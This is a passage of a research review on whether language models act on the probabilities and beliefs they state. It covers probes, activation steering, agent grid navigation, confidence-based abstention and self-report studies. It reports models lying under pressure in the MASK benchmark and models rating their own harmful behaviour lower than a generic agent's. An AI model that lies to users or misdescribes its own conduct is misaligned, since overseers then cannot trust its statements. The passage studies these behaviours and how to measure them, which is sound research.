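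Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, studied a repeated game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Asking players for their beliefs changed how they played, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose possible payoffs were very unequal.

Asking people for their beliefs after they move carries a different risk, that they will state a belief that justifies the move. Nyarko and Schotter point out that players asked beforehand could do something similar if they have already decided what to do.

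The order of the questions works differently for a language model when the two come in separate calls. Kingston and colleagues always asked for the belief after the move, but they never showed the model its move, so the stated belief could not have been a justification for it. They did not test the reverse order, which would be most informative if the model could see its stated belief while choosing.

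Mannekote and colleagues tried something close to this by adding the models' own predictions to the role-playing prompt. The correlation between predictions and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about 0 for Gemma. Showing a model an earlier answer can therefore make it more consistent, as in Pal and colleagues' challenge experiment, but does not always do so.

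Joshi collected both answers in a single response, so one could influence the other, as with the combined replies in the World Cup study. Asking for each answer in a separate call avoids this but adds noise. Joshi cites a study of the party game Mafia in which asking again about an unchanged situation produced a different answer 34.8% of the time.

### Whether the gap is peculiar to models

People often fail to act on their stated beliefs, even when they are paid for good decisions. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't show that a model is hiding its real beliefs or has none, any more than it shows this about the participants who contradicted themselves in almost half of their games.

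The size of the gap is harder to compare. In Kuhn poker, where chance is also 50%, Qwen's moves matched its stated beliefs 63% of the time and Mistral's 67%, not far below the students' 76%. But the students played a different game and stated a belief just before each choice, while the models answered two prompts that described the opponent differently. The models are also small, so their results are weak evidence of how the best current ones would compare. Giving a current model the students' game, with the same instructions, would be a much fairer test.

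Some of the models' failures look different from people's. Overall, OLMo's moves matched its stated beliefs no more often than random moves would have, and the GPT models in the Metaculus experiment bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. People in both human experiments were inconsistent, but on average they followed their stated beliefs more often than chance.

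## Evidence from inside the model

When a model's bet contradicts its stated probability, the model may never have worked out how likely the event was, or it may have had a good estimate that didn't affect the bet. Researchers can't tell which from answers and bets alone. If they have access to the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes, they can look for the estimate there, and can change those numbers to see whether the decision changes. Companies rarely give outsiders this access, so the internal results below come from open models, most of them small.

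### Reading information with a probe

A language model processes each token through dozens of layers. At every layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for that token, and these are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads information from them. To build one that detects true statements, a researcher gives the model many statements already labelled true or false, records the activations at the end of each, and fits a weight to every number in the list. The probe then estimates

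Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researcher tests the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it. If a medical record includes the patient's name, a probe could probably learn to read the first letter of that name, although the letter has no bearing on the diagnosis. A simple probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to change that information in the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

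### Early comparisons of answers and internal information

Several studies up to 2023 had found that probes judged facts slightly more accurately than the models' own answers did, and some researchers concluded that the models were lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both very weak by current standards. These are the results for GPT-J:

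| Questions | Model's own answers correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK, factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% |

If a model encodes the truth but outputs something else, it should often be confidently wrong when the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues found many such cases only in the CREAK dataset, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, the model or the probe had low confidence. The probes did better largely because they were better calibrated, though the model's answers were more reliable on some questions. A weighted average of both predictions raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%.

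Even the CREAK result is weak evidence of lying. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were no better than guesses, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results substantially. The probe had also learned from labelled examples that the model had never seen. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

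*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024) compared a model's answers with its token probabilities. For example, one can ask a model which result of a die roll is most likely, or give it a text that stops just before the result and read the probability of each possible next word. The paper calls the model's reply a stated answer and the probabilities a revealed belief, and found that the two often differed considerably. This matters for agents because their actions are also continuations of a text, so a model that can answer a question about the odds may still choose an action that doesn't fit them.

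However, the right token probabilities depend on the sentence. After "the die landed on", each face of a fair die should get a probability of one sixth. After "the most likely diagnosis is", a good model should put almost all its probability on the leading diagnosis, even if the patient has only a 15% chance of having it. Reading that probability as the model's belief that the patient has the condition would make a sensible model look far too confident.

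### Splitting a bad move into two losses

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* used probes to study decisions rather than facts. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a 9 × 9 text grid. It had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model was shown the whole grid and whether it was carrying the key, reasoned without a length limit, and moved up, down, left or right. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 games. The researchers also made it choose a move at each step before any reasoning.

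They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining the three gave a probability for every possible state of the game, which they treated as the model's belief. They inferred what the model wanted from its moves, by giving each state a value v and assuming that

Pr(move) = e^(v of the state it leads to) / (sum of the same term over all four moves).

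The fitted values are those that make the model's actual moves as likely as possible. This method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose the probes indicate a 60% probability that the agent is in cell A and a 40% probability that it is in cell B, and only two moves are worth considering.

| Move | Value from A | Value from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Right | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |

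An agent that knew its position would go up from A and right from B, and would average 4.6. An agent that goes right without knowing its position averages 2.4 less. Of that loss, 1.6 is the belief-action gap, because the agent could have averaged 1.6 more by going up, even without knowing its position. The other 0.8 is the value of knowing the position, which the agent could not have gained without more information.

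These are the average losses over all the decisions, in the units of the inferred values:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the moves closer to the best choice given the decoded belief, but that belief became less precise. In states held out of the probes' training, the probes' top prediction of the agent's position was within one step of the truth 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The belief-action gap in those states fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but the total loss fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.670.

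### How much the gap depends on the measurements

The loss of precision probably comes more from the probes than from the model's understanding of the game. The model had access to the whole prompt, including its position on the grid, at every step. After reasoning, the probes read only the last three tokens before the move, where the activations may contain more about the coming move and less about the agent's location. In a comparison on 15 states, the model correctly answered every question about whether a neighbouring cell was blocked, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

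A bigger problem is that the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. On states not used to fit them, they predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four available moves. The moves before reasoning were also very unevenly distributed, so always guessing the most common one might have done as well as the inferred values. If those values barely describe the model's preferences, a move that goes against them is poor evidence that the model acted against its preferences.

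A value model that predicts the moves well will usually rank the chosen move highly, so the gap tends to be smaller. Some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore have occurred only because the second set of values fitted better. The researchers also fitted the two sets separately, so their units may not be comparable. The gap fell under every setting they tried for how sharply choices respond to value, but this does not make up for the weak predictions.

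The researchers also fitted the same kind of value model to the shortest routes instead of the language model's moves. In a related experiment with a four-room grid, this raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They conclude that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than the language model's behaviour does. But the value model was fitted to correct routes, so if the activations encoded the agent's position, the value model could have learned which positions were closer to the goal even if the language model had never computed this.

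The paper's simplest evidence doesn't depend on inferred values. In three decisions, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly said the way was blocked when asked separately. The researchers picked these from a set of failures, so these cases don't show how often this happens. The question may also have led the model to check a wall it had overlooked when moving.

### When the model settles on a move

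The researchers next studied how choices develop during reasoning in 1,276 decisions. They interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, made the model choose immediately and recorded the probability of each move. This resembles Smolin and Wilder's branching method, with many branches along one piece of reasoning. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move never changed.

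The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the move the model finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where the researchers found a sentence announcing the move, that sentence came a median of 523 tokens after commitment. So in a typical decision, the second half of the reasoning did not change the move, although the model still wrote as if it were deciding.

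Commitment by this definition can be identified only in hindsight. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the changes became rarer gradually rather than stopping suddenly. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that the preference would change again. A process that slowly became more stable would also have a last change, so the halfway point does not necessarily mark a distinct moment of decision.

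Throughout the model's reasoning on 46 decisions, the researchers asked it six questions about the state of the game, covering the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the model's preferred move came with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, the model got all six answers right throughout.

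The six questions left out the most important belief, which was about the route, so the unchanged answers don't show that the model changed its mind for no reason. A player can know exactly where the nearby walls are and still misjudge which route is shorter. If the model revised its estimate of the route, its new move would fit its new belief even though its six answers stayed the same. The researchers could have detected this by asking at each point how many steps each move would leave to the goal.

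### Editing the reasoning and the activations

Editing the reasoning that comes after the model commits to a move can still affect the move. The researchers took part of the reasoning from one decision and attached it to the prompt of another, in which the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the attached reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the actual grid.

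A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers added a remark in which the model seemed to double-check the grid and conclude that its second choice was correct. The model switched to the suggested move every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of the same kind changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The false remark gave no reason, so the model followed its written conclusion over a grid it could still see.

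Changing the activations was much less effective. A probe reading the activations for the last 12 tokens of the reasoning could estimate fairly well how decided the model was. The researchers then tried activation steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations to push them in a particular direction. Pushing towards a specific move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Copying all the activations for those 12 tokens from another decision produced the intended move 20.8% of the time.

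These failures don't show that the model ignored the information in those activations. The median piece of reasoning was 1,480 tokens long, so the earlier text was still available to the model and could have outweighed an edit to the last 12 tokens. The researchers also had no steering direction known to work in this model, so they could not tell whether the method was too weak or the location was wrong.

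### Changing a model's confidence

Steering has worked much better in simpler decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to answer every question. In a separate run, they could also decline, and the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A sensible model should decline more often when it is less sure, just as it should search more often when it is less sure in the trivia experiment by Pal and colleagues.

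The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option in the first run, corrected to match the model's accuracy on other questions. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence predicted which ones far better than the questions' difficulty or subject did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

To test whether a model's confidence causes it to answer or decline a question, researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They computed a "high confidence" direction by taking the model's average activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and subtracting the average on 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They then added or subtracted multiples of this direction while the model considered 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of these without steering, 66.5% under the strongest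 push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

This shows that the direction affects the decision, but not that it represents only confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, in a task where declining was already an option, so the direction may partly represent an inclination to decline. Since the model always picks its most likely option, anything that raises the probability of declining far enough will make it decline.

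The same problem affects their estimate of how the steering worked. They attribute 67% of its effect to a shift in confidence from declining to answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. But shifting probability from one option to another is almost the same as changing the choice, so the 67% does not show that steering first changed a separate belief about the answer.

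Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to answer only when their confidence was above a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o took both the threshold and its own confidence into account. According to the fitted equation, it was equally likely to answer or decline when

threshold ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points.

| Confidence | Threshold at which GPT-4o answered half the time | Correct threshold |
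|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 80% | 46% | 80% |
| 100% | 82% | 100% |

With 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already declining half the time at a threshold of 46%. Confidence can therefore strongly influence a model's decisions and still leave a large gap between belief and action. Confidence here means a corrected token probability, which the model never wrote down. If GPT-4o's own estimate was lower than that probability, it may have followed the instruction more closely than the table suggests.

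The other models differed. Gemma hardly ever declined to answer at most thresholds until the researchers reworded the instruction. They tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Its later results show that it could use a threshold with the right prompt, but not that it usually would. This dependence on the prompt may help explain why the models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* kept answering under heavy penalties.

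### What a written confidence measures

Written confidence also helped predict when each of the four models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, so it contained information about the decision that those probabilities did not. The two measures were moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and written confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

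In his later paper on reported confidence, Kumaran tried to identify what that was. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, answered questions and rated their confidence before being told they could withdraw their answers. Each model then received its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

Kumaran scored how well the confidence ranked the answers, using the same measure as Smolin and Wilder's concordance index. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, written confidence scored 0.16 higher on average at predicting whether the model would keep an answer than at predicting whether the answer was right. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

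A difference like this can arise even in a model that is perfectly calibrated and consistent. Suppose its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and it keeps only the answers above 75%. Confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, for a score of 1. But many answers at 70% are right and some at 90% are wrong, so confidence scores only 0.72 at predicting correctness. The difference of 0.28 arises entirely because chance affects whether an answer is right but not whether the model keeps it.

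Kumaran recognised this and ran a further test on the four models that answered without reasoning. He removed the part of each written confidence rating that the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the models would keep their answers, with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median score of 0.49. He concludes that written confidence partly measures readiness to commit to an answer, separately from the evidence that the answer is right.

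The remainder could also be a mistaken belief. Suppose a model is more confident in answers that contain famous names, even though those answers are no more likely to be right. It would also be more willing to keep those answers. The model would then be acting on what it believes, like the students in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment who followed their own inaccurate forecasts.

### A decision before the question

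Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B, using activations from just after it had answered and before the prompt mentioned withdrawing the answer. One probe predicted whether the model would later keep its answer, with a score of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct scored only 0.66. When the later decision was predicted from activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered, the score was 0.68, so most of the information that predicted the decision appeared once there was an answer to judge.

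Written and token-based confidence together predicted the model's decision with a score of about 0.82, but the activations contained information about the coming decision that neither measure captured. The written confidence may reflect only part of the internal state that determines the action, which could produce a gap between the model's stated beliefs and its actions.

Other evidence suggests that a model's written confidence and whether it answers depend on activations at different points in the text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering at the answer's last token changed the confidence a model later wrote, but steering at the answer's first token or the token just before it did not. In the experiment on Gemma 3, however, steering just before the response had a very large effect on whether the model answered. If both results hold in the same model, an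 intervention could change whether it answers while barely changing its stated confidence.

Kumaran's own steering experiment avoids the main objection to the Gemma 3 result because its steering direction came from the model's written confidence, not from whether it declined. He derived the direction from activations recorded before the model had the option to withdraw its answer, then removed the part it shared with a direction for token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with the remaining part made it withdraw more answers. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it withdrew only about 15% of its answers without steering. The experiment used only one model and 200 test questions.

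None of these experiments steered a model's confidence and then offered it a bet at stated odds, which would test the connection more directly. If steering changed both the probability the model wrote and the odds at which it accepted the bet, the two would probably depend on a shared estimate. If steering changed only one, researchers would know where at least part of the belief-action gap comes from.

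## Using a model's answers as evidence about its decisions

Most people who rely on a language model can't examine its activations, so its answers are the only evidence they have. A hospital might ask a model how likely a patient is to have kidney disease in order to explain why the model recommended a test last week, to predict whether it will recommend one for the next patient, or to judge whether it told a patient the truth. Each purpose requires a different relationship between the model's answers and its actions.

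A model's answer explains its decision only if the answer reflects what produced the decision. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the user, and a developer would fix these two faults differently. If the agent says it is 95% sure, overconfidence is the right explanation only if the agent would have asked more questions had it given the diagnosis a lower probability. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* raises a similar worry that a model recommending job candidates could rely on race or gender while giving other reasons. An employer could test for this by changing the name on an application and seeing whether the recommendation changes, but could not detect it from the model's reasons alone.

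A model's stated probability can predict its decision without causing it, as long as the two vary together. That relationship must hold in the situation where the model will act, and the probability should predict the decision better than a simple guess, such as assuming the model will do what most models do.

To judge whether a model's statement was honest, an evaluator needs to know what the model believed when it made the statement. A bet that contradicts the statement doesn't establish that belief, because noise or a dislike of betting could also explain the mismatch. The evaluator needs a separate measure of the belief, taken when the model has no reason to mislead.

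### How MASK identifies a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as saying something one believes to be false with the intention that the listener will accept it. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and includes a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The prompt might ask for a press statement in which the truth would be inconvenient. The test then has four steps:

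1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record what it says.
2. Ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, also ask two indirect questions about related details.
3. Have another language model convert each response into a definite answer, or mark it as unclear.
4. If the neutral answers agree, treat them as the model's belief, and count the statement as a lie if it contradicts them.

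The benchmark does not count an evasive statement as a lie. If the model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark records "no belief", which doesn't count as a lie either. It scores accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4% and says so under pressure therefore counts as inaccurate but honest.

Ten models from early 2025 or before lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

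GPT-4o was also asked afterwards whether its statement had been true, with a prompt meant to take it out of any role it had been playing. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of clear cases. This agreement is only partly independent support for the verdicts, because the follow-up draws on the same knowledge as the neutral questions.

The number of attempts also affects the score. In Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public version of the benchmark, users can give the model each pressure prompt several times, and a lie on any attempt counts as a lie for that prompt. A model that lied 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, would have a lying rate of 30% with one attempt and 83% with five.

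### When the elicited belief is unreliable

Inconsistent neutral answers make a model look more honest. Suppose two models each contradict their usual answer under pressure 40% of the time, but one has a consistent belief on 90% of the examples and the other on 60%. If lying is unrelated to consistency, their measured lying rates will be 36% and 24%, although they are equally willing to lie. Leaving out the examples with no consistent belief, as Ren and colleagues do in some of their analyses, would give both models a rate of 40%.

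One of the benchmark's main results is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often, so they had more opportunities to be counted as lying, which could explain part of the decline.

A model that is only guessing can be mistaken for one that is lying. If it answers yes or no at random, its three neutral answers will agree a quarter of the time, and its statement under pressure will contradict them in half of those cases, so one case in eight would wrongly count as a lie. If its answers to the two indirect questions are also random, all five answers will agree one time in 16, and the rate of false accusations falls to about 3%.

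Repeating a question can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Suppose training has taught a model to give a reassuring answer to any neutral question about a drug's safety, while its decisions fit a more pessimistic belief. An honest warning under pressure would then count as a lie, and the reassuring falsehood as honest. A pressure prompt could also change what the model believes, so Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claimed to present new evidence.

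MASK treats beliefs as definite answers, but most of the beliefs in this report are probabilities. A model that considers an event 55% likely may answer yes to every neutral question. If it then answers no under pressure, MASK would count that the same as if the model had been 99% sure. A test for probabilities would have to compare numbers. If a model's neutral estimates average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, noise could explain a claim of 30% under pressure but not one of 60%.

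### Asking models to describe themselves

Another way to predict a model's behaviour is to ask the model about it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, personality questionnaires designed for people. They also tested the models on tasks such as a risky card game and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people suggests, compared with 50% expected by chance.

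Telling a model to be agreeable greatly increased its self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to the user. However, the test may have been too hard, because broad personality traits only weakly predict specific actions in people too, and there is no strong reason to expect a trait to affect a language model the way it affects a person.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions in the task itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game. They varied the temperature and system prompt, and measured whether a model's answers and behaviour changed together.

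| Behaviour | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers matched their behaviour about as well as people's do, but this was partly because the questionnaire had apparently influenced what the models did next. The models' stated intentions about giving in to users were fairly similar whether the two shared a conversation or not (a correlation of 0.59), but their actual behaviour was unrelated across the two set-ups (−0.02). With separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relationship overall between answers and behaviour.

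A fourth task, on implicit bias, had correlations of −0.59 and −0.66. When a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to give more stereotyped answers. The stated intention could still help predict behaviour if the user knew that the correlation was negative.

A model may correctly predict its own behaviour without drawing on anything specific to itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* using nine sets of behavioural tests and nine models, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then compared several ways of predicting where a behaviour would be more common.

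| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

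The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking the model about itself. The 0.04 is low partly because models often gave the same answer for every situation, which scored zero. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

On tests of harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. On MASK, one of the nine tests, models' own descriptions had a correlation of only 0.08 with where they lied, compared with 0.73 for other models' behaviour.

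Questionnaires written for language models have not done much better. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour, though it reached 0.40 for wordiness. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), all 25 models rated themselves as fairly unimpulsive, but most tended to act impulsively in scenarios based on the same questionnaire statements.

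These results concern a model's opinion of itself, but the probabilities it states about the outside world may be more useful. Smolin and Wilder found that written probabilities were fairly good measures of a model's latent belief, especially in highly capable models. To predict whether a model will recommend a kidney test, it may therefore be better to ask it how likely the disease is than what it would recommend. No study here compared the two questions on the same cases.

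### What would make the number a belief

A probability can predict a model's decision even if the probability is not a belief. But explaining the decision by what the model believed, or calling one of its statements a lie, assumes that the model has beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what having beliefs involves.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. They argue that bets and payments are poor ways to find them, because nobody can really pay a model. They propose four standards for an internal representation to count as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a philosophy paper, gives a short version of each:

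- **Accuracy:** it should be true on matters where one would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should fit logically with the system's other beliefs.
- **Uniformity:** it should occur across different subjects.
- **Use:** it should help produce the system's output.

Suppose a probe decodes a 40% chance of kidney disease from a model's activations. If the same probe also decodes sensible probabilities for football matches, the model represents probability with some uniformity across topics. If changing the represented chance of kidney disease to 10% stops the model from recommending a test, the model uses that representation to make its decision. On this approach, a stated probability reports a belief only if it matches a representation that meets both conditions.

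Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationist definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote, attributes beliefs and desires to a system based on how well they predict its actions, so applying it doesn't require access to the model's activations. But different combinations of beliefs and desires can predict the same actions, as with the homeowner buying insurance. A model that recommends a test whenever a patient's real risk is above 50% might estimate the risk correctly and consider a missed case and an unnecessary test equally bad. Or it might estimate half the real risk and consider a missed case three times as bad as an unnecessary test.

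Researchers asking whether language models have beliefs and desires can consider both the models' internal representations and their dispositions to act, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) does.

Some sceptics, such as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, argue that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they still came to have accurate beliefs about many things. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may not meet their standards for belief.

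A more practical doubt is whether a model has one belief to report. Smolin and Wilder point out that a belief might belong to the underlying model, to one conversation or to a character the model is playing. If it belongs to a conversation, a probability given in another conversation is evidence about a similar belief, not a report of the same one. If it belongs to a character, a neutral answer given outside the role may not be what the character believes, so the character could contradict that answer without lying. MASK avoids obviously fictional role-play for a related reason, and its prompts ask for text that could mislead a real audience. A false press statement would harm the people it misled whichever view of belief is right.

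### Checking a stated probability before relying on it

A user who wants to predict a model's decisions can test the connection without settling these questions. The earlier experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Take a few hundred cases like the ones the model will face, and give it the same information, instructions and tools that it will have in practice.
2. Ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If the decision prompt contains useful evidence, such as a market price, include it in both.
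3. Repeat each question several times, then average the probabilities and record how often the model chooses each action.
4. State the payoffs and vary them, so that the correct threshold changes.
5. Count how often the decision conflicts with the average probability, and report the cases far from the threshold separately.

Separate conversations matter because a model with its earlier answer in its context may act just to match it, as in the work by Kocielnik and colleagues. But if the model will have its stated probability in its context when it acts in practice, the test should include it too.

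Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise. Suppose a model's answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their average is 10 points from a threshold. A single answer would fall on the wrong side of the threshold about 16% of the time, while the average of five independent answers would do so only about 1% of the time. Cases right at the threshold will still produce mismatches, but these matter little.

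Varying the stakes reveals habits that a single set of payoffs can hide. A bettor with linear utility who gives an event a 40% chance should refuse an even bet but accept one at 2:1 or 4:1. A model that accepts every bet would look consistent if the researcher offered only the 2:1 bet. The mismatch rate needs a baseline for the same reason. If the stated probabilities imply that 85% of patients should be tested, a model that tests everyone will have a mismatch rate of only 15%, even if it ignores the probabilities.

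The number of cases limits what the result can show. If a decision conflicts with the probability in 40 cases out of 200, the mismatch rate is 20%, with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028.

If a model's answers and decisions disagree in 20% of 200 cases, the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 14% to 26%. A second model with a rate of 26% on another 200 cases would not be clearly worse. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 cases. Asking five times about each of 40 patients doesn't count as 200 cases, because answers about the same patient tend to agree. Even if a model had no mismatches in 200 cases, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%.

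A low mismatch rate supports predictions about similar cases with the same model and prompt, but a new version of the model needs a new test. The rate doesn't explain any single decision. It also can't show that the stated probability is honest, because a model could state a false number and act to match it.

### Applying the decision rule in code

The user can also avoid the belief-action gap by asking the model only for a probability and using ordinary code to make the decision. If missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, the code recommends a test whenever the probability is above one third. Prophet Arena used a fixed rule of this kind to place its bets. The decision then no longer depends on how it is worded, or on a model's tendency to avoid gambles or ignore the stated severity of each error. The user has to state explicitly how bad each error is, and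 can change these values without testing whether the model will follow the new instruction.

However, the code's bets are only as good as the probability it uses. The model in the earlier startup example gave success a 70% chance and failure a 15% chance. If the contract price is $0.80, code that asks about success will bet against the startup, while code that asks about failure will calculate an 85% chance of success and bet on it. Asking both questions and averaging 70% and 85% gives 77.5%, which at least doesn't depend on which question the programmer chose.

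With enough past outcomes, the code can also recalibrate the model's probabilities before applying the threshold, but recalibration can't distinguish between two patients to whom the model gave the same probability.

Because a stated probability may not be sufficient, code can even make worse decisions than the model would. In the earlier example of 100 patients who each received a probability of 30%, 30 were ill. The model diagnosed 40 patients, including 20 of the ill ones. If a missed case costs 2 points and a false alarm costs 1, the results are:

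| Who decides | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a threshold of one third | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| The model | 10 | 20 | 40 |

The code clears every patient because the stated probability, 30%, is below the threshold of one third. It follows the stated probability but loses the information that helped the model pick out sicker patients.

A model can also give useful probabilities and not act on them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, models that kept answering despite heavy penalties would have lost much less if code had decided when to answer by applying a threshold to their written confidence. A user with records of past cases can find out which problem is larger by comparing the total losses when the model decides with those when code applies the threshold to the same cases.

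Using code to make the decision also requires that someone can reduce it to a probability and a measure of how bad each possible error would be. A decision about a kidney test fits that description fairly well. An agent that must choose among hundreds of possible commands, or decide what to ask a worried patient next, will usually have to make many of its decisions itself.
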